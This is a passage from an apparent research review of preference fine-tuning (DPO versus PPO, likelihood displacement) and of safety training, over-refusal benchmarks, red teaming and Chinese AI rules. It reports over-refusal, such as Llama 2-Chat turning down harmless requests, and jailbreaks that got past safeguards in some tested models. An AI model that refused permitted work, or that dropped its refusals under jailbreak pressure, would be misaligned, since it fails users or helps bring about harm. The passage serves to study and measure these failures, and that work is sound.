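Forgetting also returned, because labs now train for reasoning, agent tasks and conversation one after another. Qwen3's largest dense model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.8 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination after its reasoning stage, and the more general stages that followed lowered this to 81.4. Alibaba accepted the drop in exchange for a more versatile model. Ai2 saw a similar trade-off in Tulu 3, where a weaker KL penalty let the model drift further during training on verifiable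 rewards and tended to lower its average score across other tests.

The remedies resemble those of 2022 to 2024. Moonshot AI added an imitation loss on selected examples to Kimi K2's reinforcement learning, much as Zhipu had done for ChatGLM. In late 2025, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage for V3.2, so that no later stage could overwrite an earlier one. In February 2026, Zhipu kept separate stages for GLM-5 but had the model learn from its own earlier versions to recover what it had lost, similar to how Meta had restored its model's ability to rhyme.

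## Direct preference methods and the faults they brought

PPO requires running several large models at once, one of which writes new responses throughout training. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that most of this was unnecessary. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs much as SFT trains it on examples. Within about a year, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and many open-source projects had adopted it. But DPO had a new fault. It could make the policy less likely to produce the responses people had chosen.

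The Stanford team said they did the work because RLHF was complex, often unstable and expensive, and a simpler method would let more people train models on human preferences.

### Replacing the reward with probabilities

The derivation starts from Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

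Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The best policy therefore determines the reward, apart from a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so this term cancels.

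The team then put this expression into the ordinary reward model loss. With $y_c$ as the chosen response and $y_r$ as the rejected one, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss does not use a separate reward model. For each pair, the developer calculates how likely both responses are under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting model, then adjusts the policy to lower the loss. The policy does not have to generate responses during training, which saves a lot of time. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu found that generating responses generally took more than 80% of PPO's training time.

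Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The push is at half strength when the policy and the reference model are identical, and it weakens as the gap between the two responses widens. The Stanford team found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

In the team's trials, DPO did at least as well as PPO. When GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, DPO's won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

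The largest model in these trials had only 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model it was trained from, so the team compared DPO with picking the best of 128 responses instead. The early evidence that DPO could replace PPO therefore came mostly from short texts.

### How the loss can hide a worse policy

Take $\beta = 0.1$, the value that both the Zephyr and Llama 3 teams used. Before training, the policy matches the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 20. The loss becomes

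$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (-5 + 20)\big) = -\log \sigma(1.5) \approx 0.20$$

A fall of 5 in log-probability makes the chosen response $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely than before. The rejected response is now about 485 million times less likely. The loss has still improved, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability.

| Change in log-probability of chosen response | Change for rejected response | Loss |
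|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +5 | −10 | 0.20 |
| −5 | −20 | 0.20 |
| −50 | −65 | 0.20 |

Most developers would want the result in the second row, but DPO's loss is the same for the last three rows. Since probabilities must add up to 1, any probability the two responses lose goes to other responses, and the pair contains no information about how good those are.

PPO has some protection here because it trains on responses that its own policy generates. If a bad response becomes more likely, it will probably be sampled soon and get a low score. Ordinary DPO lacks this check because it trains on a fixed set of pairs.

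The chosen response can become less likely during training, even though every update is meant to make it more likely. The usual explanation is that the two responses in a pair tend to be similar. A model represents similar text in similar ways, so a change that makes the rejected response much less likely can make the chosen one less likely too.

### The first reports, from Abacus.AI and Meta

Arka Pal and colleagues at Abacus.AI, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, reported the fault in February 2024. They proved that DPO's loss allows it and then observed it in training, especially on pairs whose responses differed by only a few characters. They proposed a penalty that applies when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. If the penalty were five times that shortfall, the loss in the example above would be 1.31, higher than before training.

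Two months later, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), from Meta's research lab FAIR and New York University, reported the same fault. The team wanted to improve the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat's reasoning, which preference training had so far barely helped and sometimes made worse.

For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they had the model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, which gave between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs. The dataset came with an answer key, so nobody had to judge the responses.

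They trained with DPO plus an imitation term, which rewards the policy for making the chosen solution more likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_c \mid x)}{\text{length}(y_c)}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1. They also tested the same method on MATH, a set of competition problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
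|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama 2-Chat | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Imitating the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Imitation first, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the imitation term, one round | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| DPO with the imitation term, last round | 81.6% | 20.8% | 86.7% |

On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen (correct) solutions fell during plain DPO. Imitation alone made correct solutions more likely, but it raised the likelihood of wrong ones almost as much, presumably because the two look so alike. When the team added the imitation term to DPO, correct solutions became more likely and wrong ones less likely.

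Imitating the chosen solutions first and then running plain DPO did not help on either set of mathematics problems, so the imitation had to continue during DPO. DPO's push weakens as the gap between the responses grows, and in the worked example it has already dropped from 50% to 18% of full strength. The pull of the imitation term does not weaken as that gap grows.

Pang and colleagues wrote only that the falling log-probabilities "may help explain" the lower accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO came within about two points of the improved method after one round, and the chosen solutions' log-probabilities barely rose there. The fault therefore did more harm in mathematics, where a response that differs slightly from a correct solution is often wrong.

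### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, October 2024) cites six papers that had already reported the fault, two of them with authors from the original DPO team. The Princeton researchers named it "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if probability moves from the chosen response to others that are just as good, such as a rewording. They wanted to know when it moves to worse ones.

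They reduced the problem to its simplest form, with one prompt per run and single-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. After brief SFT on the preferred words, they used DPO to train a small open model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

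Their explanation starts from the vector, or list of numbers, that a model stores for each token it can produce. In this simple case, DPO moves the model in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes most of what makes "No" a negative answer. The remaining vector can point towards an unrelated word, or even the opposite one.

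For longer responses, the researchers derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors that represent the text so far each time the model predicts a token. If $H_c$ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The team sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, the public dataset of GPT-4's judgements, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of characters that differed between responses, which Pal and colleagues had suggested counting, did not predict the fall.

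In the most worrying test, the researchers took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a refusal counted as better than a response that complied. In more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, so a small reward model chose between them.

Training had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Google's Gemma from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Much of the data had taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, like preferring "No" to "Never".

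Adding an imitation term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, worked better, raising refusal rates further. The problem also disappeared when the researchers used human-labelled responses from a varied set of models.

Razin and colleagues did not claim that such failures are common, and noted that many developers had used DPO successfully. Their dataset was also unusually narrow, consisting only of unsafe prompts. Still, a developer can easily produce near-identical pairs by accident, since sampling both responses from one well-trained model yields many of them. *DPO-Shift* (2025) likewise traces the falling probabilities to the way developers now build preference datasets.

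### Meta's changes for Llama 3

In July 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* described two changes Meta had made to DPO, which it had chosen over PPO partly to save computation.

The first was an imitation term with a weight of 0.2. Meta's Llama Team credited both Pal's group and Pang's, and said it kept the chosen responses from becoming less likely and preserved the model's intended format. It took about five months for a small company's finding to be used in one of the largest open models.

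The other change fixed a fault that the team had seen itself. Some models repeated themselves at the end of a response, and others stopped abruptly. The team suspected that the cause was the special tokens that mark where a message begins and ends. These appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so DPO trains the model to make the same token both more and less likely. Meta left these tokens out of the loss, which made training more stable.

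The same conflict might explain some of the extra length that DPO produces. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes abnormally long responses to DPO suppressing the token that ends a response, but it cites Meta's report for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Preference data that favours long answers would also lengthen responses, and could explain why DPO lengthened ChatGLM's responses more than PPO did.

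Meta was selective about its pairs too. It trained the reward model on all its usable comparisons but ran DPO mostly on the newest ones, whose responses were closer to what the current policy would write. It used only pairs in which annotators rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". This may have removed some of the near-identical pairs that Razin's team later warned about, though two equally good responses can also be completely different.

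### Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Qwen2

Smaller projects had different problems. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reported that its 7-billion-parameter model overfitted strongly during DPO. After one pass through the data, the model ranked the training pairs perfectly, which normally means that a model has begun to memorise them. But its benchmark scores kept improving with further training, and the best version was trained for three passes. Longer DPO training did lower the scores if the model had already had more than one pass of SFT.

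Zephyr's oddest habits came from its SFT data, which GPT-3.5 had written. An early version got capital letters wrong and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals and filtered out the unwanted phrases, cutting 1.47 million conversations to about 200,000. DPO may have made the model slightly too polite. When a user asked the finished model for a roast, it offered constructive criticism, whereas the SFT version had insulted the user's taste in music.

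The Hugging Face team also tried leaving stages out. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's 10-point test of conversation, the model scored 6.64 after SFT and 7.00 after SFT and then one pass of DPO. When the second pass was instead imitation of only the best-rated responses, the score fell to 6.19, so the comparison with rejected responses made a difference. DPO without SFT scored 4.76. That model had not properly learned the chat format and filled its responses with stray formatting markers.

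Ai2 followed Zephyr's recipe closely for Tulu 2, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that training remained stable at that size and that scores for open-ended conversation rose. But the models also wrote longer responses and scored lower on a multilingual question-answering test. The team attributed the lower score to its data, which was mostly in English. It left the effect of DPO on refusals, and a comparison with PPO, for later work.

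Alibaba addressed the limits of fixed data by generating new preference pairs during training. For Qwen2, in mid-2024, it first ran DPO on a dataset prepared in advance. In a second stage, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair. This online version catches some of the bad responses that ordinary DPO misses, because a response that has become too likely will appear among the samples. It also brings back the reward model and the need to generate responses during training, both of which DPO was supposed to remove. Alibaba added the merging method of Lu and colleagues to limit the loss of other skills.

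### PPO against DPO

Zhipu ran both methods on the same SFT models and compared the results on AlignBench's 683 questions, with GPT-4 as the grader. Hou and colleagues also listed DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model for comparison.

| AlignBench score out of 10 | ChatGLM-32B after SFT | After DPO | After PPO | DeepSeek-67B before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 | 6.43 | 6.69 |
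| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 | 7.20 | 7.51 |
| Role play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 | 6.91 | 7.83 |
| Open questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 | 7.58 | 7.82 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 | 5.71 | 6.13 |
| Logic | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 | 5.79 | 5.41 |
| Advanced Chinese | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 | 6.52 | 7.47 |
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 | 7.37 | 7.71 |

Both methods clearly beat SFT, but the 0.07 difference between them is too small to be strong evidence that either is better. DPO did better at writing, role play and mathematics, and PPO did better at logic and advanced Chinese. The gap was similar for Zhipu's smaller model, which scored 4.80 with DPO and 4.90 with PPO. Hou and colleagues had expected PPO to win because it used far more computation. They included only the PPO model in their human evaluation, so no human raters compared the two.

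DeepSeek said that DPO helped mainly with open-ended writing. These scores are broadly consistent with that, since role play improved a lot and logic got worse, although the largest gain was in advanced Chinese.

Research groups that tuned PPO carefully tended to find it stronger than DPO. Shusheng Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in April 2024 that PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, including competitive programming. They also showed that DPO can favour responses that appear nowhere in its data. At Ai2, Hamish Ivison and colleagues made the comparison that the Tulu 2 team had postponed, and found PPO ahead by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general use. Ai2 still chose DPO for Tulu 3 later that year, presumably because the gain was too small to justify PPO's expense.

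These results do not really contradict Meta's preference for DPO, because Meta was comparing what each method could do for a very large model with limited computation. Under that limit, a method that allows more trials may produce a better model even if its best possible result is slightly worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, concludes that the better choice depends on how flexible the model is, how much data there is and how well the assumptions about preferences hold.

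### Affiliations, funding and motive

DPO's faults are a better test of why researchers looked for problems than length bias or reward hacking, which OpenAI and Anthropic had described before Meta and the Chinese labs took up RLHF. DPO was not public until May 2023, so nobody could have read about its faults before then.

The researchers who noticed the falling probability of chosen responses do not seem to have been motivated by alignment. Pal and colleagues worked for a company that wanted better models. Pang and colleagues were trying to get more mathematics problems right, and their paper names no outside funder. The Princeton team's supporters included the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, the defence research agency DARPA and the Simons Foundation. None of these exists to fund AI safety, and nor do the backers that the Stanford team listed for DPO itself,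 which include the Office of Naval Research and several Stanford programmes. Funding is only a rough guide to what researchers care about, but their stated aims support the same conclusion.

The fault was also fairly easy to find. DPO already calculates the log-probability of every chosen response, so a developer only has to plot it. Finding the drop in refusals took more initiative, because someone had to train on unsafe prompts and then count the refusals. Ordinary concern for product safety would be enough reason to do this.

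Some of the materials came from safety-motivated researchers. The Stanford team tested DPO on OpenAI's summary comparisons and on 170,000 of Anthropic's dialogues. Princeton's single-token experiments used statements from a dataset built to look for worrying tendencies in models, an effort led by Anthropic researchers. But Pang's team found the fault using school mathematics problems, so the discovery did not depend on these materials.

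Alignment research had more influence on the study of over-optimisation, in which a policy gets worse as it is trained harder on an imperfect measure. The Stanford team had asked in 2023 how this would show up in DPO. In June 2024, Rafael Rafailov, Yaswanth Chittepu and others answered by adapting an OpenAI study of reward models. They found that summary quality often peaked before the model finished its first pass through the data. Zephyr's makers had seen their scores improve over three passes and had no obvious reason to look for such a decline.

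### DPO alongside reinforcement learning

Meta said in 2025 that too much SFT or DPO had limited Llama 4's later reinforcement learning. It published no measurements to support this, but the mechanism is plausible. If a model finds a working method for a problem 10% of the time, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 81% of the time, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. If earlier training has cut that 10% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is below 2%.

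*Thomson* (2026) reports the opposite. Its developers trained an existing model further on proprietary documents, then ran two stages of DPO, the first on a broad mixture of preferences and the second on research tasks for agents. They found that the resulting model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Both accounts may be right, since the Thomson team skipped the separate SFT stage and aimed its second round of DPO at the kind of work that followed.

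The largest Chinese labs now rely mainly on reinforcement learning, but DPO remains common in open projects. Ai2 used it for Olmo 3 in November 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still has a full chapter on it, with instructions for running it in Hugging Face's training library.

The developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, used DPO as recently as October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training the 70-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning before DPO, so that DPO could not restrict what the model explored. The developers began DPO with fixed pairs scored by a large Qwen model, then moved to online DPO. They also trained the model to follow the project's written charter, using a method in which it learns from its own outputs.

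## Safety training, false refusals and government rules

Meta and the Chinese labs worked hard to stop their chat models from giving harmful answers. Their main reasons seem to have been product safety and, in China, the law. Safety training also caused false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks unsafe. Meta described both in its account of Llama 2-Chat, but outside researchers soon found that the problem of false refusals was worse than Meta's figure for ordinary prompts suggested.

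### How Meta rewarded safety

Touvron and colleagues first had annotators write prompts meant to draw out unsafe responses, along with safe responses for the model to imitate. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe responses were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so the team switched to having annotators compare responses, as it had for helpfulness.

The guidelines covered criminal activity, hateful or harmful content (including anything that encourages self-harm), and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Any company that offers a chatbot to the public has reason to worry about these, whether or not future models become hard to control.

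Meta trained a separate reward model for safety on its own safety comparisons and about 44,000 of Anthropic's comparisons on harm, with some helpfulness data mixed in. It also trained the model to label individual responses as safe or unsafe. This extra training raised the share of unsafe responses the model caught from 73% to 90%, using a cut-off score of 0.5.

During PPO, Meta used the safety score as the reward if it had flagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. Meta published both scores for some sample responses, so readers can see how this rule would treat them. In one prompt, the user asks for insults for a comedy roast. In another, the user asks the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is an abomination, and invites her out for a slice after work.

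| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used if the prompt is not flagged | Score used if the prompt is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a crude insult for the roast | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accepts the pizza invitation, in character | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Declines the pizza invitation and calls the language inappropriate | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

The insult gets a low score whether or not the prompt is flagged, because its safety score is below 0.15. Of the pizza responses, the acceptance scores much higher than the refusal unless the prompt is flagged. Then helpfulness no longer counts, and the pointless refusal scores higher. Nothing suggests that Meta flagged this prompt, but the example shows how a mistaken flag could teach a model to refuse.

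The threshold of 0.15 limited false alarms. With a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, it would flag 550 of every 1,000 unsafe responses, along with about 68 safe ones. A higher threshold would flag more unsafe responses, but probably more safe ones too.

### Red teaming

Meta also had people try to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and outside vendors. Some were experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, law or civil rights, and others worked in creative writing. After each exercise the team used the conversations for further training.

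The team tracked progress by counting how many prompts per person per hour led to a response that broke the rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Each new version also rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise. The hourly rate is the better evidence, since a model can learn to reject known prompts without getting much safer against new ones. The testing covered only responses in English.

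On an automatic test of toxic language, the share of toxic responses fell from 24.6% for the largest base model to 0.01% for its chat version.

The red teamers also checked whether the model could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and Meta called the findings marginal. Alignment researchers worry about such weapons too, but a company would want to keep its product from helping to build them regardless of its views on controlling future AI. Product safety therefore seems to have been the reason for all of Meta's safety work in 2023.

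### More safety data, more false refusals

Anthropic had reported in 2022 that harmlessness training could make a model overcautious, so Meta had reason to expect the same problem. To measure it, Meta trained six versions of the model, each on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. It then scored the versions with its two reward models.

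The average safety score rose sharply with more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. On these numbers, safety looked free.

Staff who used the models noticed otherwise. Versions with more safety data answered some questions more conservatively. With all the safety data, the model turned down the pizza invitation. Asked how "sex in a pan" tastes, it warned against sexual activity with inanimate objects. (It is a dessert. The version with no safety data didn't know that either, and described a spicy Thai dish.)

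The team then trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted the unjustified ones, excluding requests the model could not carry out, such as joining a video call. Even when trained on all the safety data, the model falsely refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, which the team had written to look dangerous but be harmless. One asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model replied with a warning about cocaine.

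An average can easily hide a fault this rare. If one response in 2,000 drops from a helpfulness score of 0.8 to 0.05, the average falls by less than 0.0004. Meta's staff found the problem by using the model, which any commercial developer could have done. Touvron and colleagues borrowed part of their method for measuring it, modelling the borderline set on OpenAI's work on GPT-4.

What counts as a false refusal is also partly a product decision. Meta presented the comedy roast example as a success because the model refused to write offensive jokes when trained on at least half of the safety data. Someone preparing for an actual roast might call that a false refusal.

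Context distillation, the Anthropic technique that had inspired Ghost Attention, caused similar trouble when Meta used it for safety. Using instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" improved many poor responses but made some good ones worse. When asked whether the Republican Party's elephant stands for being fat and lazy, the model had correctly explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast, but after context distillation it lectured the user about stereotypes. Meta therefore used the method only on adversarial prompts, and kept the new response only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

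### Outside tests and Meta's response

Users of Llama 2-Chat complained about its refusals soon after its release in July 2023. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) turned such complaints into a test, *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill weeds. They added 200 unsafe questions for contrast, then read every response themselves.

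| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat with Meta's original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Meta's original system prompt for Llama 2-Chat instructed the model to be helpful "while being safe" and listed many kinds of content to avoid. With this prompt, the model refused 24 of 25 questions about harmless settings such as video games and sport. Without it, the model explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but still refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

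Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were reacting too strongly to particular words. Touvron and colleagues had noticed this with words such as "bomb". But a low refusal rate isn't enough. Without its safety prompt, Mistral 7B answered almost everything, including the most dangerous questions. GPT-4 came closest to a good balance. It refused all but one of the unsafe questions, but also half of the questions about fictional characters' private details.

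The 38% here is compatible with Meta's 0.05% because Meta used ordinary prompts, while the 38% came from questions chosen to provoke false refusals. Neither figure measures how often a typical user would get a false refusal.

Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after Röttger and colleagues published early results and others complained. This was a simple fix, and outside criticism had prompted it within months. The test owed little to alignment research, since its design followed earlier work on checking software and hate-speech detectors.

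For Llama 3, in July 2024, Meta's Llama Team measured false refusals as well as unsafe responses, because a model that always refuses is safe but useless. The team added borderline prompts to both the SFT data and the preference pairs, and adjusted the mixture to keep both error rates low. The smaller model needed a larger share of safety data than the bigger one to become equally safe. The team also found that the model learned more from safety pairs when the two responses were very different. This fits the later Princeton finding that DPO on pairs of similar refusals can make a model refuse less.

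False refusals continued after Llama 2. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested newer models, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 types of safe prompt. It also surveys remedies, including adjusting a model's internal representations and training it to reconsider its first refusal.

### What Chinese labs had to train for

At Zhipu, Hou and colleagues trained a single reward model on their annotators' combined judgements of helpfulness and safety. This avoids Meta's problem with mistaken flags, because helpfulness always affects the score. It also makes the balance harder to adjust, because if annotators are too cautious, the developer has no separate safety score to give less weight.

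Zhipu's rule against content likely to cause controversy had no direct equivalent in Meta's risk categories, and a general-purpose assistant will often have to discuss controversial subjects. Hou and colleagues did not explain the rule, but by the time they published in April 2024, Chinese law gave every company offering a public chatbot a strong reason to avoid certain kinds of controversy.

That law was China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts research that isn't released for public use. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The same article bans discrimination and the promotion of terrorism, violence and obscenity,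 much of which Meta also trained its models to avoid.

Several of the rules reach directly into preference fine-tuning:

- Developers must write clear rules for annotators, train them and spot-check their work.
- A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it to the authorities and correct the model, for example by further training.
- A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.
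- Inspectors can ask a company to explain its training data and annotation rules.

Companies that refuse to correct violations can have their services suspended.

The details followed in February 2024, in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its document lists 31 risks, from subversion to breach of privacy, and tells providers to deal with problems through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also sets pass marks:

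| Test | Smallest sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responses free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

With the smallest allowed sample, a model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 bad questions and no more than 15 of the 300 good ones. The good questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

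China had an official limit on false refusals less than a year after Meta reported the fault. Llama 2-Chat's false refusal rate of 38% on XSTest would have been far above that limit, although XSTest's questions were chosen to be difficult. The Chinese limit is easier to meet than it looks, because providers write their own question banks and may run the assessment themselves.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, turned the document into a national standard, in force since 1 November 2025. It keeps the 90% pass mark and requires models to answer every question except obviously extreme ones and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft it. The editors of the English translation, at the Center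 for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, found it unclear how far China could enforce the stricter measures amid fierce competition.

### Why regulatory demand is a separate motive

The state's legal demands can conflict with what customers want, since a user who asks about a banned subject would usually prefer an answer. A company that obeys the law to stay in business has a commercial motive in a sense, but if a Chinese lab finds a fault while preparing for a compulsory test, this does not show that market pressure alone would have exposed it.

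The rules also differ from alignment research in their aim, since they mostly govern what a model may tell the public today. TC260 did address the control of future systems in the 2024 document, telling providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological weapons. But none of these dangers is among the 31 risks, so the required tests don't cover them.

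US government tests suggest how far these rules shape the models. In December 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking gave answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese that matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on average. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

One would expect this if developers did just enough to satisfy a domestic regulator. It doesn't prove that they did, because Chinese-language web text is censored, and a model could pick up official views from it without special fine-tuning.

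### How well the safeguards held up

CAISI has also tested whether Chinese models refuse dangerous requests, with mostly poor results. In September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around safety training. The American models tested responded to 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

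CAISI has a political interest in such comparisons. The Trump administration asked it to study Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as a matter of presentation.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had a better record by 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used jailbreaks. But it did not refuse any of 10 tasks that asked it to develop software exploits without openly malicious wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on any of these safeguards.

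Later in July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported a similar result for Moonshot's newer model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. Because a British institute took part, this finding depends less on American policy.

A model could do badly on these tests and still satisfy Chinese rules, which put far more weight on political content and discrimination than on exploits. The rules also cover a whole service, which can screen users' messages before they reach the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so any filters in Z.ai's service did not apply. CAISI also pointed out that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals by further training.

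### Developers that no longer fit the label

Some of these developers have since made commitments about more advanced AI. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, Meta and Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe AI risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The accompanying tests covered deception and self-replication.

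Meta's current policy is its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier framework in April 2026. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Loss of control was a new category, as Meta noted when it announced the update. Meta said that Muse Spark went through extensive safety evaluation under the updated framework before its release (Fortune, 2026).

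Meta also promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down and avoid seeking power by coercion. It said its safety reports would disclose unwanted behaviour that training had encouraged, such as reward hacking and scheming. A Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments. Companies sometimes adopt such policies to please governments, so the document doesn't prove what Meta's leaders believe. But Meta now has staff whose job is to look for the kinds of failure alignment researchers predicted.

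Whether the label "without safety motivations" fits therefore depends on when the work was published. Llama 2 and the Chinese reports of 2023 came before any of these commitments, and Zhipu published its account of ChatGLM's training a month before the Seoul summit. Meta's Llama 3 report came out two months after the summit. The report's work on false refusals still looks like ordinary product improvement, but by then Meta had publicly promised to manage the risks of more advanced AI.

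## Sycophancy and other faults that raters reward

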